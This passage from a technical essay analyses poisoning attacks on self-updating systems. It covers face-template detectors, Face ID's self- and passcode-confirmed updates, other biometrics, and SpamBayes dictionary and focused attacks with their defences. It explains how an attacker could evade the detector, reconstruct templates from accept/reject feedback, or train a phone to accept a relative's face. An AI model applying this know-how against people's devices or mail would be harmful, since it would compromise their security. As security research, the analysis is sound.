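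Let *c* be the average of the template and *x<sub>i</sub>* the *i*-th new sample. The direction of that update is the difference Δ*<sub>i</sub>* = *c* − *x<sub>i</sub>*. The detector calculates the cosine of the angle between two successive directions,

cos *θ* = (Δ*<sub>i</sub>* · Δ*<sub>i+1</sub>*) / (|Δ*<sub>i</sub>*| |Δ*<sub>i+1</sub>*|).

The cosine is 1 if both samples lie in the same direction from the average, 0 if their directions are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An attacker's samples all lie in the direction of his own face, so their cosines should be high. If the cosine exceeds a limit, the system treats the samples as poisoned and removes them.

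To set the limit, the researchers compared attack sequences with more than 1.1 million genuine updates. They grouped the genuine pictures by a shared feature, such as facial hair, glasses, an age range of three years or a similar head angle, because shared features also push samples in one direction. The equal error rate was between 4.0% and 7.6% for facial hair, age and head angle. It was higher for glasses, at 11.3% to 14.6%, and sunglasses were especially hard to distinguish from attacks. The researchers suggest that sunglasses were rare in the training photographs, so the networks had not learned to ignore them.

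With the mean-based rule, the detector caught over 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's own photographs. This strong result is hard to reconcile with FaceNet's equal error rate, which was 7.7% for all kinds of change together. Two injections allow only one comparison, which should miss about 7.7% of attack pairs. Perhaps the first two attack samples resemble each other more than later ones do.

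The paper reports that the detector worked about as well with the other matching rules, but it would protect a nearest-sample system much less. The detector needs two attack samples to compare, and 40% of attacks on FaceNet had succeeded after one injection, or 86% with recent weighting. An attacker who succeeds that early can stop before injecting a second sample.

### False alarms at twenty updates a day

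The researchers gave the detector's errors as rates per comparison, which don't show how often an owner would encounter them. Suppose a phone updates its template 20 times a day and compares each new sample with the one before. At a false alarm rate of 7.7%, it raises about 1.5 false alarms a day (20 × 0.077), or about 560 a year. If the errors are independent, at least one occurs on 80% of days. If attackers target one phone in a thousand each year, there will be more than half a million false alarms for every real attack.

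Whether that matters depends on how the phone responds to an alarm. If it quietly deletes the two samples involved, the owner loses about three updates out of 20 and notices nothing. If it asks for a passcode, the owner types one or two extra passcodes a day, which some owners would tolerate. A warning message would be useless, because owners would learn to dismiss it long before a real attack.

The errors would also affect some people more than others. At the single limit that gives 7.7% overall, the detector misses fewer attacks than at the limit chosen for glasses alone, so it must also flag people in glasses more often than the 14.3% measured for them with FaceNet. Someone who has just bought glasses would get at least three false alarms a day, just when their template most needs to change.

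A phone's false alarm rate could be higher still. The test used each person's photographs in random order, and photographs in a public collection come from many different occasions. Someone who unlocks a phone ten times at the same desk produces pictures with the same light, camera angle and hairstyle, so successive updates will often move the template in the same direction.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every eight days if they were independent. The actual rate would be higher, because genuine changes in appearance last, so one false alarm makes another more likely. The requirement would also give the attacker at least one more injection before the system reacts.

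### Logins between injections and sideways steps

The detector compares each update only with the previous one, and in the test the attack samples were consecutive. On a phone in use, the owner's logins would fall between them. If an attacker borrows the phone once a day while its owner unlocks it fifty times, no two attack samples are consecutive. The detector would compare each of them with genuine samples, which would not be expected to point towards the attacker's face.

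Under the mean-based rule, the owner's logins also make the attack much slower, because they add to the history that the attacker has to outweigh. With an attack share of one in 51, he could hardly move the average. Under the nearest-sample rule, the logins hide the attack without slowing it down. The phone could compare each update with the last hundred instead of only the last one, but with a 7.7% false-alarm rate per comparison, almost every update would raise an alarm. The limit for raising an alarm would have to be far stricter, which would catch fewer attacks.

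An attacker who knew about the detector could also vary his direction. Suppose he alternates between left and right, placing each sample as far to the side as it is towards his face. In the cosine formula, the sideways parts of two successive directions then cancel the forward parts, giving (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0, as for unrelated updates. Each sample must still stay within the acceptance radius, so each step forward shrinks to 71% of its former length. In the earlier calculation for the mean-based rule, the attack would take about eleven injections instead of seven.

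The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts in this way, and glasses may not give him such fine control. If they do, adapting puts him at only a small disadvantage. A detector that measured the total movement over many updates would pick up the steady drift behind the alternating steps, but it would also flag a user who grows a beard, which is the same difficulty that template sanitisation has.

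### Limits on failed attempts

The attacker in the Oxford experiment did not know the template or the boundary around it, but a system's answers can leak both. In *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) reconstructed face templates from a system that kept them encrypted and answered only "accept" or "reject".

Their method treats the acceptance region as a ball with the template at its centre. In two dimensions, three points on the edge of a circle are enough to calculate its centre. A face template with 512 numbers takes 513 points. The attacker first tries other people's features until the system accepts one, which takes about 1,000 attempts at a false accept rate of 0.1%. He then locates each point on the edge by repeatedly halving the interval between an accepted entry and a rejected one. With 20 attempts per point, the total is

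1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260.

In this way, the researchers recovered 97.6% to 100% of templates almost exactly, depending on the system. When they added a model of what human faces look like, which rules out most possible answers, they needed about 2,000 attempts.

This attacker submits lists of numbers directly to the matcher, so the result applies mainly to services that receive features over a network. Someone standing in front of a phone can't choose his features so exactly. But an attacker can learn something about the boundary from any refusal, and Rahimi and colleagues recommend strict limits on the number of attempts and checks for series of attempts that search for the boundary. Such limits are already standard for passwords. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, requires services to restrict failed attempts.

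Lovisotto and colleagues report that Face ID has a limit of five failures in a row. Such a limit would stop the reconstruction at its first stage, because at a false accept rate of 0.1%, five attempts give the attacker a 0.5% chance of finding an accepted entry. Once he has one, however, he can reset the count by submitting it again whenever he nears the limit. If he lives with the phone's owner, the owner's own logins reset the count for him. A limit therefore also has to count failures over days or weeks.

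Such limits would seriously hinder a poisoner who doesn't know the network. In the Oxford test, most of these attackers never got a sample accepted, so they would soon have been asked for a passcode. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) similarly calls an earlier attack on voice recognition unrealistic under the usual restrictions because it needed up to 25 attempts.

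Limits on failed attempts would do little against an attacker who knows the network. With 79% of his chosen samples accepted, the chance that any given five in a row would all fail is about one in 2,500. Even if his glasses worked only half the time, that chance would be one in 32. Against the nearest-sample rule, he usually needs no more than three accepted samples, and he may well get those before he reaches the limit.

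## Apple's Face ID and updates confirmed by a passcode

After failing to recognise a face five times, an iPhone requires the passcode. If Face ID almost recognises somebody who then types the passcode, the phone may also add that person's face to its template. Face ID combines this confirmed update with self-update, which needs no passcode.

### Two ways into the template

Face ID projects infrared dots onto a face to measure its depth and takes an infrared picture. A neural network turns both into numbers, which the phone compares with the numbers from enrolment. Apple's *Facial matching security*, a page of its current security documentation, describes two ways the phone stores new numbers alongside the old ones.

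Face ID can update itself after a successful match. If the new scan is good enough, Face ID may keep the numbers computed from it and use them for a finite number of further matches before discarding them.

Face ID makes a confirmed update after a near miss, a scan that scores too low for a match but above a second, lower threshold. If the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards, Face ID takes another scan and adds it to the template. It discards the addition after a finite number of matches, when the user stops matching it, or when somebody resets Face ID.

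In the Cagliari system, a picture needed a higher score to change the template than to gain access. With a confirmed update, a face that scores too low to unlock the phone can still change the template if the user enters the passcode. Self-update can follow a beard as it grows, since each day's face still matches. Somebody who shaves off a full beard may no longer match, and the template can then adapt to the new face only if they enter the passcode.

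Apple has hardly changed these rules since it introduced Face ID with the iPhone X. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) describes both kinds of update in almost the same words as the current page, but has added scans expire after a certain number of unlocks rather than matches. Matches also include payments and sign-ins to apps, so an added scan may now expire sooner, unless Apple also changed the number, which it doesn't publish. The older wording also left it unclear whether the phone would delete an addition confirmed by a passcode when either condition for deletion was met or only when both were, whereas the current wording requires only one. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025), a notice for users, also mentions both kinds of update.

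### What Apple does not publish

*Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) puts the odds that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at less than one in a million. It gives no such figures for updates, including how good a scan has to be, how close a near miss has to come, how many matches an added scan lasts for, or how many added scans the phone can hold.

It also doesn't give the odds of a false match for a template that has been updated for a year. Enrolling a second appearance in Face ID raises those odds to as much as one in 500,000. Scans added by updates presumably raise the odds too, though perhaps by less.

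Apple doesn't say whether a self-update needs a higher score than unlocking does, or whether the matcher uses the closest stored scan, an average or something else. It also doesn't say whether the scan Face ID takes after the user enters a passcode has to resemble anything already in the template. Most importantly, it doesn't say whether Face ID compares a new scan only with the enrolment data or also with scans added since.

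Apple's patents show designs its engineers have considered, but not which of them the company uses. *Multiple enrollments in facial recognition* (Mostafa, Gernoth and Ho, 2019) describes a phone that stores enrolment templates in a part of its memory that only a reset can clear. The patent's examples have six or nine such templates, which together form an anchor. The phone stores additions in a separate part of memory, where it can delete them.

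The phone first stores a promising scan as a temporary template, and adds it to the others only if later scans match it well enough. In one version, a scan needs a higher score to become a temporary template than to unlock the phone. The most important question is which templates the phone compares new scans with, and the patent allows the enrolment templates, the added ones or both.

MacTech's *Apple granted patent for virtual templates for facial recognition* (2021) describes another design, in which the phone collects temporary templates from successful unlocks and later picks one, such as the median, as an extra template. An attacker who supplied only a few of the temporary templates would have little effect, because the median would still look like the owner.

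### How far additions can stretch the template

The published description shows why the comparison rule matters, but not which rule a real iPhone follows. Suppose faces are points on a number line, with the owner's enrolled face at 0. Suppose also that the phone accepts any face within an acceptance radius of 1 from the nearest stored scan, and never deletes the enrolment data.

If every addition must lie within 1 of the enrolment data, an addition at 1 lets the phone accept faces as far out as 2. Further additions can't extend this limit, so the phone will never accept a person whose undisguised face lies at 2.5.

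If a scan can be added because it is close enough to an earlier addition, the limit disappears. A scan added at 1 allows another to be added at 2, and the phone then accepts faces as far out as 3, including the person at 2.5. After a chain of *k* such additions, the accepted region reaches *k* + 1 radii from the enrolment data, until the additions expire.

The comparison rule also determines whether an attacker loses access when scans expire. Suppose his face lies at 1.8, and he has used a disguise to add a scan at 0.9. His undisguised face now unlocks the phone. If the phone compares new scans only with the enrolment data, it won't add scans of that face, because 1.8 is too far away. When the scan at 0.9 expires, he loses access and needs the disguise again.

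If earlier additions count, his first undisguised unlock can add a scan at 1.8, and later unlocks can replace that scan before it expires. If an added scan lasted for 200 matches of any kind, and the phone made 50 matches a day, he would have to unlock it about every four days, which a colleague or partner could easily do.

Confirmed updates extend the template further because they start from a near miss. If a near miss can be as far out as 1.3 and the fresh scan falls at the same point, one confirmed addition extends the accepted region to 2.3, even when the phone compares new scans only with the enrolment data.

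A limit of two radii keeps a stranger out only if his face is more than two radii from the user's. In the Oxford experiment with FaceNet, a stranger was about 1.6 radii away under the nearest-sample rule, so even comparing additions only with the enrolment data would not have kept him out. With a radius below about 0.7 instead of 0.90, a stranger would be more than two radii away, and that comparison would work. Face ID's published odds suggest a much stricter radius than FaceNet had in that experiment. But a sibling's face is closer than a stranger's, so comparing additions only with the enrolment data might still let a sibling in.

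An averaging matcher would be far less sensitive to the comparison rule. Suppose the template is the average of nine permanent enrolment scans and three additions. The permanent scans would prevent an attacker from ever moving the average by more than a third of a radius, even if he supplied all three additions, kept replacing them, and only had to place each within one radius of the current average. This limit is Kloft and Laskov's ceiling, *ν*/(1 − *ν*), where the attacker's share *ν* is a quarter.

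### Expiry is different from a finite window

Apple's rule that additions expire protects the owner better than a finite window would, because it deletes only what the phone has added. In a finite window, enough new scans would eventually push out the enrolment data. Apple describes its rules for discarding data as applying only to new scans, and it mentions no way to remove the enrolment data except a reset.

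A retention limit also causes problems for owners whose appearance has changed for good. Suppose a man's new beard puts his face 1.2 radii from his enrolment scans, and he gets in with the help of additions that expire. If earlier additions count in the comparison, his daily unlocks renew them. The strict comparison rule, which excludes them, hinders him in the same way as it hinders an attacker. The phone can't update from his successful matches, so he has to repeat the near miss and the passcode each time a confirmed addition expires, or enrol again.

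*Biometric Backdoors* likens its infinite window to Face ID's process, although Apple had stated in 2017 that Face ID's additions expire. On an iPhone, the paper's attacker would at least have to renew his access, and might need his disguise again. Expiry would do much less to prevent his first break-in, since a few injections can be enough.

*Biometric Backdoors* also cites Apple's documentation to support using a single threshold for access and updates. Apple doesn't publish either threshold, and its patent includes a version with a stricter threshold for updates. The Oxford results are good evidence about the systems the researchers built, but they don't give a success rate for attacks on Face ID.

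An owner who suspects that the phone has learned someone else's face can reset Face ID. According to Apple, this deletes all the stored face data, so the owner has to enrol again. Apple documents no way to delete only the data added since enrolment, although a design that stores those additions separately could offer one.

### What a passcode proves

A correct passcode shows that the person using the phone knows the passcode, but not whose face the camera saw. The owner usually provides both. But some people share their passcode with a partner or child, and thieves watch people type their passcodes in public. Face ID normally also checks for attention, but this only confirms that the person's eyes are open and looking at the phone.

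A confirmed update also involves two scans, which may show different people. Suppose a daughter narrowly fails to unlock her mother's phone with her face. If the mother then types the passcode, the next scan probably shows the mother, and the update does no harm. If the daughter knows the passcode and types it herself, the next scan shows the daughter.

No simple comparison of scans solves this problem. If the second scan had to resemble the first, the phone would learn the daughter's face but not the mother's. If the second scan had to match the enrolment data, the phone would correctly ignore the daughter's face, but it would also ignore an owner who had just shaved off a beard, which is the kind of case the confirmed update is meant to handle.

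The near-miss threshold does more to keep strangers out. If it lets through a hundred times as many people as the access threshold does, fewer than one stranger in 10,000 would qualify, by Apple's figure for random matches. A thief who has seen the passcode can unlock the phone with it, but his face will almost certainly be too different from the owner's for the phone to learn. He could try to disguise himself with glasses of the Oxford kind, and knowing the passcode would help him because the disguise would need a lower score than it would to unlock the phone directly.

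Close relatives are best placed to misuse an update confirmed by a passcode. Two checks work best together when people who can pass one are unlikely to pass the other, but a relative may both know the passcode and resemble the owner. The limit of five failed attempts doesn't stop a relative who can enter the passcode after each failure and try again.

### Two brothers and a ten-year-old

Two family cases from November 2017, the month the iPhone X went on sale, show how hard it is to tell from outside what a phone has learned. In the first, two brothers posted a video in which both unlocked the same phone. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* reports that the phone rejected the second brother, then unlocked after he put on black-rimmed glasses. It looked like an ordinary false accept.

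The brothers explained in a follow-up video that Face ID had not recognised the second brother at first. He had entered the passcode several times after failed attempts, after which the phone began to accept his face. iMore described this as training the phone rather than fooling it, and BGR's *Video Of Face ID Failing To Tell Brothers Apart Is Actually Misleading* gave the same explanation. All three reports rely on the brothers' account, so they don't confirm one another.

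The account fits Apple's description of confirmed updates, but it's unclear why the passcode had to be entered repeatedly. If the phone used a simple nearest-sample rule, adding one scan of the second brother should have been enough to let him in. Perhaps his early attempts didn't count as near misses. The matcher may also give a single added scan little weight, or require later scans to support it, as the patent suggests. Nobody recorded which attempts changed the template, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

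In the second case, a ten-year-old boy in New York unlocked his mother's iPhone X the first time he looked at it, just after she had set it up. *Mom's iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old's Face* (Korosec, 2017) quotes the father's complaint that the depth map must have been inaccurate, since the boy's face was smaller than his mother's and a different shape. The father also blamed the network that detects spoofing with photographs and masks, but the boy was presenting a real face.

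The family experimented further at WIRED's suggestion. When the mother enrolled her face again, the phone did not unlock for her son. A few hours later, she enrolled once more under indoor night-time lighting like that of her first enrolment. Her son unlocked the phone on his third and sixth tries, and consistently after that. His father said nobody had ever entered the passcode after a failed attempt.

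This denial rules out only confirmed updates, so it doesn't support MacRumors's conclusion that Face ID had never learned the boy's face. Self-update needs no passcode, and the phone could have kept a scan each time the boy unlocked it. His first unlock was a false accept, because his mother had only just enrolled and the phone couldn't yet have learned his face. Apple warned at the time that the odds of a false accept are different for children under 13. The later improvement could well have come from self-update, and his father also thought the phone had learned the boy's features.

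The evidence that the phone learned the boy's face is suggestive but incomplete. He succeeded twice in his first six attempts. If his chance had stayed at one in three, the chance of ten successes in a row would have been about one in 59,000. But WIRED doesn't report how many attempts followed, and the boy may have learned how to hold the phone. Also, if the phone had stored the scan from his successful third attempt and used a nearest-sample rule, his fourth and fifth attempts should have succeeded, but they failed.

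The second enrolment may have kept the boy out because it deleted learned scans of his face, or because the mother enrolled in better light. Testing one change at a time would have distinguished between these explanations.

Anecdotes like these show that a relative can get past Face ID straight after enrolment and, if the brothers' account is correct, can also train the phone to accept him. They don't show how often either happens, because people post videos of surprising successes and not of the many relatives whom Face ID correctly refuses. They also concern the first version of Face ID, and Apple may have changed its networks and thresholds since then. A better test would enrol many pairs of siblings, record every attempt and passcode entry, and compare pairs who used the passcode after failures with pairs who didn't.

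### What somebody with the passcode gains

A person who knows an iPhone's passcode can already unlock it, but he could still gain from training it to accept his face, because some actions require a face and won't accept a passcode instead. The most important examples come from Stolen Device Protection, which Apple introduced after reports of thieves who watched people type their passcodes and then stole their iPhones. The feature is on by default from iOS 26.4, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026).

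Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* sets out the rules for a phone away from familiar places such as home or work. Using saved passwords, opening a locked app or erasing the phone requires Face ID or Touch ID. Riskier actions, such as changing the passcode or the Apple Account password, or adding or removing Face ID, require a match, an hour's wait and then another match. A thief with only the passcode therefore cannot read the saved passwords or enrol his own face.

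Apple (2025) claims that even a thief who knows the passcode can't use the features that require a face or fingerprint. That is true only if the passcode can't help him get Face ID to accept his face. Apple's listed examples of protected actions may be incomplete, but they don't include Face ID updates confirmed by a passcode. Apple also doesn't say whether Face ID suspends these updates while the extra protection applies.

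If Face ID doesn't suspend them, a thief who resembled the owner could narrowly fail to match, type the passcode and let the phone add his face. He could then use his face to open the saved passwords and, after an hour's wait, change the account password. He wouldn't need to open the settings, so he would get around the rule against enrolling a new face. Very few thieves look enough like their victims to do this, so the risk to most owners is small, though it is higher if the thief is the owner's brother.

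Relatives, however, mostly use the phone at home, where the passcode works as usual by default. A relative who knows it can read the saved passwords there without training Face ID to accept his face, and he could openly enrol his face as the second appearance if the owner hasn't used it. Training Face ID becomes useful to him if the owner has applied the extra protection everywhere, an option that Apple's *Use Stolen Device Protection on your iPhone* calls "Always". It also helps with apps that require Face ID and don't accept the passcode, which Apple told developers in 2017 was possible. A banking app, for example, might open for the relative's face but not for the passcode he knows.

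Face ID may also keep accepting a trained face after the passcode changes. Suppose a couple separate, and the phone's owner changes the passcode to keep the former partner out. If the phone has learned the former partner's face, it may accept that face until the additions expire or the owner resets Face ID. But the former partner won't know the new passcode. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, an iPhone requires the passcode after a restart, after 48 hours without an unlock, and when nobody has used the passcode to unlock it for six and a half days and nobody has used a face or fingerprint for four hours. For most people, the last rule applies about once a week, after a night's sleep. Whenever the phone requires the passcode, the former partner has to wait until the owner enters it.

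Suspending confirmed updates away from home would close the loophole for thieves but also hurt some owners. A user quoted in *Stolen Device Protection May Protect You From Accessing Your Own Device* warns that owners may have to erase and restore their phones if Face ID stops recognising them, for example after surgery, a shave or a broken pair of glasses. This warning is overstated for owners who can go home and use the passcode, although the same user reports that his phone has sometimes failed to recognise his home as familiar. For a traveller with a new injury, a near miss followed by the passcode may be the easiest way to regain access to the protected features.

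Apple could reduce this conflict by delaying the effect of a confirmed update. When the phone is away from familiar places, a newly added face could unlock it but could not authorise the protected actions until an hour had passed or the original enrolment data had matched again. The hour would give the owner of a stolen phone time to mark it as lost, which is the purpose of the existing delay.

### Touch ID, Optic ID and Windows Hello

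Apple's other biometric systems also learn from use, but the company describes them in less detail. Touch ID reads fingerprints, and Optic ID recognises the iris of somebody wearing the Vision Pro headset. Microsoft's Windows Hello signs users in to a computer with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. The table compares the update rules as Apple and *Biometric Backdoors* describe them.

| System | When it updates | Outside check | Stated limit on added data |
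|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID, self-update | After a match of good quality | None | A finite number of matches |
| Face ID, confirmed update | After a near miss | Passcode | A finite number of matches, or until the user stops matching it |
| Optic ID | After each successful match | None | None |
| Touch ID | As use reveals overlapping parts of the fingerprint | None mentioned | None |
| Windows Hello, in 2020 | Not described | PIN or password | Not described |

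The Touch ID sensor reads only part of a fingertip at a time. With use, Touch ID extends its map of the fingerprint by adding new parts that overlap with parts already in the map. If those parts include earlier additions, the map grows through a chain of links, as in the number line example. The chain is necessary because scans of opposite edges of the same finger may have nothing in common. The finger also limits the chain, since the map can't grow past the edge of the print.

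An attacker would need to get around that limit with a fake print that joined some of the owner's ridges to some of his own. If Touch ID accepted the fake and added all of it to the stored map, the map would then include part of his own finger. Apple doesn't say whether any check would prevent this. The fake print would already unlock the device, so he would gain only the convenience of using his bare finger later.

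Apple says the chance that a random person could unlock a device with Touch ID is less than one in 50,000 with one enrolled finger and up to one in 10,000 with five, so the risk grows in proportion to the number of fingers. A fingerprint map that expands with use might also raise the risk slightly, though longer scans could make matching more reliable. Apple publishes no figure for a map that has grown for months.

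Apple says it updates Optic ID's template because the visible part of the iris and the size of the pupil vary with the light. Ageing gives little reason to update, since Venkataswamy and colleagues found that irises change little even over several years of childhood. One part of Apple's guide says that Optic ID updates the template after every successful match, while another says that it saves data only from some attempts that it judges useful. Neither mentions expiry. Lighting varies within a limited range, so a system could in principle collect the useful variations early and then stop learning, which would leave an attacker much less time to poison the template.

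*Biometric Backdoors* cites Windows Hello as an example of updating that always needs an outside check. Users had to re-enter their PIN or password before the system changed the template. The description dates from 2020, and Microsoft may have changed the process since.

Under that rule, the Oxford attacker could sign in without a PIN if his glasses worked as a disguise, but the computer wouldn't learn from his disguised face. A relative who knew the PIN could still add his own face, much as the second brother did, unless Windows Hello also checked that the new face resembled the old one. The rule also requires more effort from honest users. Face ID can adapt to a slowly changing face without any extra steps, while the owner of a Windows computer would have to confirm every change with a PIN or password.

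## Spam filters that retrain on incoming mail

People label messages as spam, which gives spam filters an outside check much like the PIN in Windows Hello. This labeling does little to prevent poisoning, because an attacker can write messages that recipients correctly mark as spam but that still train the filter to block legitimate mail.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) demonstrated data poisoning on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Blaine Nelson extended the experiments in his dissertation. He had earlier shown that the effort needed to attack a classifier with an infinite window grows exponentially.

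### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into words and other short pieces of text, such as parts of web addresses. For every word, it counts how many training messages contain it. If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate ones, the word's raw score is

*p* = *s*/(*s* + *h*).

A word that had appeared once, in a spam message, would get the maximum score of 1. To avoid such hasty judgements, the filter pulls the scores of rare words towards the neutral value of 0.5. If *N* training messages contain the word, its final score is

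*f* = (0.5 + *N* · *p*)/(1 + *N*).

SpamBayes scores a new message using up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. A statistical test combines the word scores into two numbers, *S* and *H*. *S* is close to 1 if nearly all the words indicate spam, and *H* is close to 1 if nearly all of them indicate legitimate mail. The message's score is (1 + *S* − *H*)/2. By default, SpamBayes accepts a message that scores up to 0.15, marks it as spam above 0.9, and otherwise marks it as "unsure". If there is strong evidence on both sides, *S* and *H* are nearly equal, so the score is close to 0.5 and the message is marked "unsure".

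Nelson and colleagues consider marking a legitimate message "unsure" nearly as bad as marking it "spam", because the user has to go looking for the message either way. The figures below therefore include both as lost mail.

### Why a correct label doesn't help

In the study, an organisation retrains SpamBayes regularly, for example once a week, on all the mail its users receive, so anybody who can send them mail can add to the training data. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but can't choose its headers, and the filter always learns his messages as spam.

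Suppose the training data consist of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "scaffolding" has appeared in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0.05. The attacker now sends 101 messages that contain the word. Retraining raises its score to 0.90, which counts as strong evidence of spam. The score of a common word is much harder to change. If "meeting" has appeared in 2,500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.17 to 0.19.

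An infinite window protected the network detector because each new point was weighed against all the past data. SpamBayes counts each word separately, so a rare word has little past data to protect it, even in a very large collection of mail.

A spammer could poison the mail used to retrain a filter, making it block so much legitimate mail that users switch it off and see his advertisements. A company bidding for a contract might instead use poisoning to make the filter block a rival's bid.

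People had argued about this kind of attack for years. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) quotes a claim by the mail-security company Postini that ordinary words in spam can cause false alarms once users correct the filter's mistakes. Nelson and colleagues later tested this mechanism. Much of the early evidence, though, concerned a different problem. In a 2004 experiment by Wittel and Wu, random words added to spam worked against SpamBayes but not against another filter, CRM114. The review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) lists this experiment as poisoning, but Nelson and colleagues classify it as evasion because the added words were meant to get a message past the filter without changing what it had learned.

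### A hundred copies of a dictionary

The simplest attack is to email the victim a dictionary. If the filter learns to treat nearly every English word as a sign of spam, legitimate mail will look like spam too. Nelson and colleagues tried this on the TREC 2005 collection of 92,189 messages, whose legitimate mail comes largely from the energy company Enron. They used a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list includes slang and common misspellings. They also simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word.

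Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, repeated the attacks and later ran them on a smaller set of training mail. The table gives the share of legitimate mail lost when the attacker supplied 1% of the training messages.

| Words in each attack message | About 10,000 training messages | About 1,000 training messages |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% | 95% |
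| 90,000 frequent Usenet words | 37% | 53% |
| English dictionary | 18% | 35% |

Without an attack, the filter trained on about 1,000 messages lost about 3%. The two realistic attacks harmed this filter more than the larger one, probably because it had seen fewer words in legitimate mail, so the attack messages were its only evidence about the rest. A list of 25,000 Usenet words caused a 19% loss in the larger filter, as much as the whole English dictionary did.

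The 1% figure understates how much material the attacker supplies. When the English dictionary attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained seven times as many words as all the genuine mail, or about 88% of the total words.

A limit of 5,000 words per message would make the attack considerably harder and would affect fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages. Nelson objects that an attacker can spread the dictionary over several messages, but each copy of the Usenet list would then take 18 messages. To send as many copies as before, the attacker would need 1,818 messages instead of 101, or about 15% of the training mail. Nelson also objects that the collection's makers had removed many attachments, so real mail may be longer.

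*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) tested attack messages no longer than ordinary spam against a related word-based filter trained on about 16,000 genuine messages. Accuracy began to fall rapidly only after more than 20,000 attack messages, when the attacker supplied over half of the data. The filters differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that very long messages account for much of the dictionary attack's effect.

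### Blocking one expected message

An attacker can block a particular message without sending a whole dictionary. To block a rival's bid, for example, he can send the victim spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees, along with phrases from the usual bidding template. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. Its messages are of ordinary length, so a size limit wouldn't stop them.

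In the 2008 experiments, the researchers picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 others. They then added 300 attack messages, which the paper gives as 16% of the original mail, though it is 6%. When the attacker had guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

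The attack worked much better in Nelson's later experiments. When the attacker knew half of each target message's words and there were 101 attack messages among 10,000, the filter blocked more than 90% of the targets. This time Nelson gave the attacker a fixed share of each target's words, instead of letting the share vary by chance, and excluded targets with 100 words or fewer. Chance matters most in short messages, so both changes suggest short messages are harder to block reliably.

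Nelson also considered a spammer who sends harmless text, perhaps from a newspaper, under the headers the spammer normally uses. Some recipients won't mark these messages as spam, so the filter learns to associate the headers with legitimate mail. Without an attack, SpamBayes let through about 10% of the spammer's later messages. When the attack supplied 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes let through more than 80%. It still blocked other spam, which had different headers.

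### Testing each message before learning from it

Before the filter learns from a message, Nelson and colleagues' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how much harm learning from it would do.

1. From mail with trusted labels, draw 100 training messages and a separate quiz set of 100 messages. Do this three times.
2. For each pair, train one filter on the training messages alone and another on the same messages plus the candidate.
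3. Count how many quiz messages each filter gets right, with separate counts for spam and legitimate mail, and average the change over the three pairs.
4. Repeat the test with 50 other trusted messages to find out how much a harmless message normally changes the results.
5. Reject the candidate if either average falls more than three standard deviations below the median for harmless messages.

The training sets are small on purpose. One message among 10,000 would change almost nothing, but one among 100 can have a measurable effect.

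In an invented example, each quiz set contains 50 legitimate messages, and harmless candidates change the number recognised by a median of 0, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The limit is then 0 − 3 × 1.2 = −3.6.

| Candidate (invented counts) | Quiz 1 | Quiz 2 | Quiz 3 | Average change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary message | 48 → 31 | 47 → 28 | 49 → 34 | −17 | Reject |
| Ordinary spam | 48 → 48 | 47 → 46 | 49 → 48 | −0.7 | Learn |
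| Spam naming a rival bidder | 48 → 47 | 47 → 47 | 49 → 49 | −0.3 | Learn |

The last message passes because none of the quiz messages is the bid it is meant to block.

In the first trial, which used training sets of 20 messages, each dictionary message caused the filter to recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages in a quiz set of 50. Ordinary spam reduced the number by at most 4.4, so a simple limit on this loss separated the two. In Nelson's larger test, the defence again rejected every dictionary message.

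The defence caught only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when he knew all of them. In the second case, the filter still lost 79% of the targets, compared with 100% without the defence. Removing a quarter of the attack messages achieves little because the words in the remaining ones still appear far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes focused attacks as a persistent challenge.

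The defence also rejected about 3% of harmless messages. After training on the rest, the filter recognised 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%, but caught 87% of spam, up from 80%. Nelson suggests that some genuine messages do more harm than good as training data. He also warns that the test could delay learning about a new kind of spam, because the first examples may look more like legitimate mail than known spam.

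This takes a lot of computing. Each candidate message requires training three more filters and producing 300 quiz verdicts, so a service that learned from a million messages a day would need 300 million extra verdicts daily.

Nelson tested the defence on messages that each contained a whole dictionary, not on dictionaries split across many short messages. Each short message would worsen the quiz results less, so some might pass the test. A limit on the harm from any single message could then fail as a strict update threshold did for faces.

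### Resetting the thresholds

In Nelson and colleagues' other defence, the filter learns from every message but adjusts its thresholds afterwards. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when the original thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 no longer separate them.

The filter trains on half of the available mail and scores the other half. For any possible threshold *t*, it counts the spam messages that score below *t* (*A*) and the legitimate messages that score above it (*B*), and calculates

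*g*(*t*) = *A*/(*A* + *B*).

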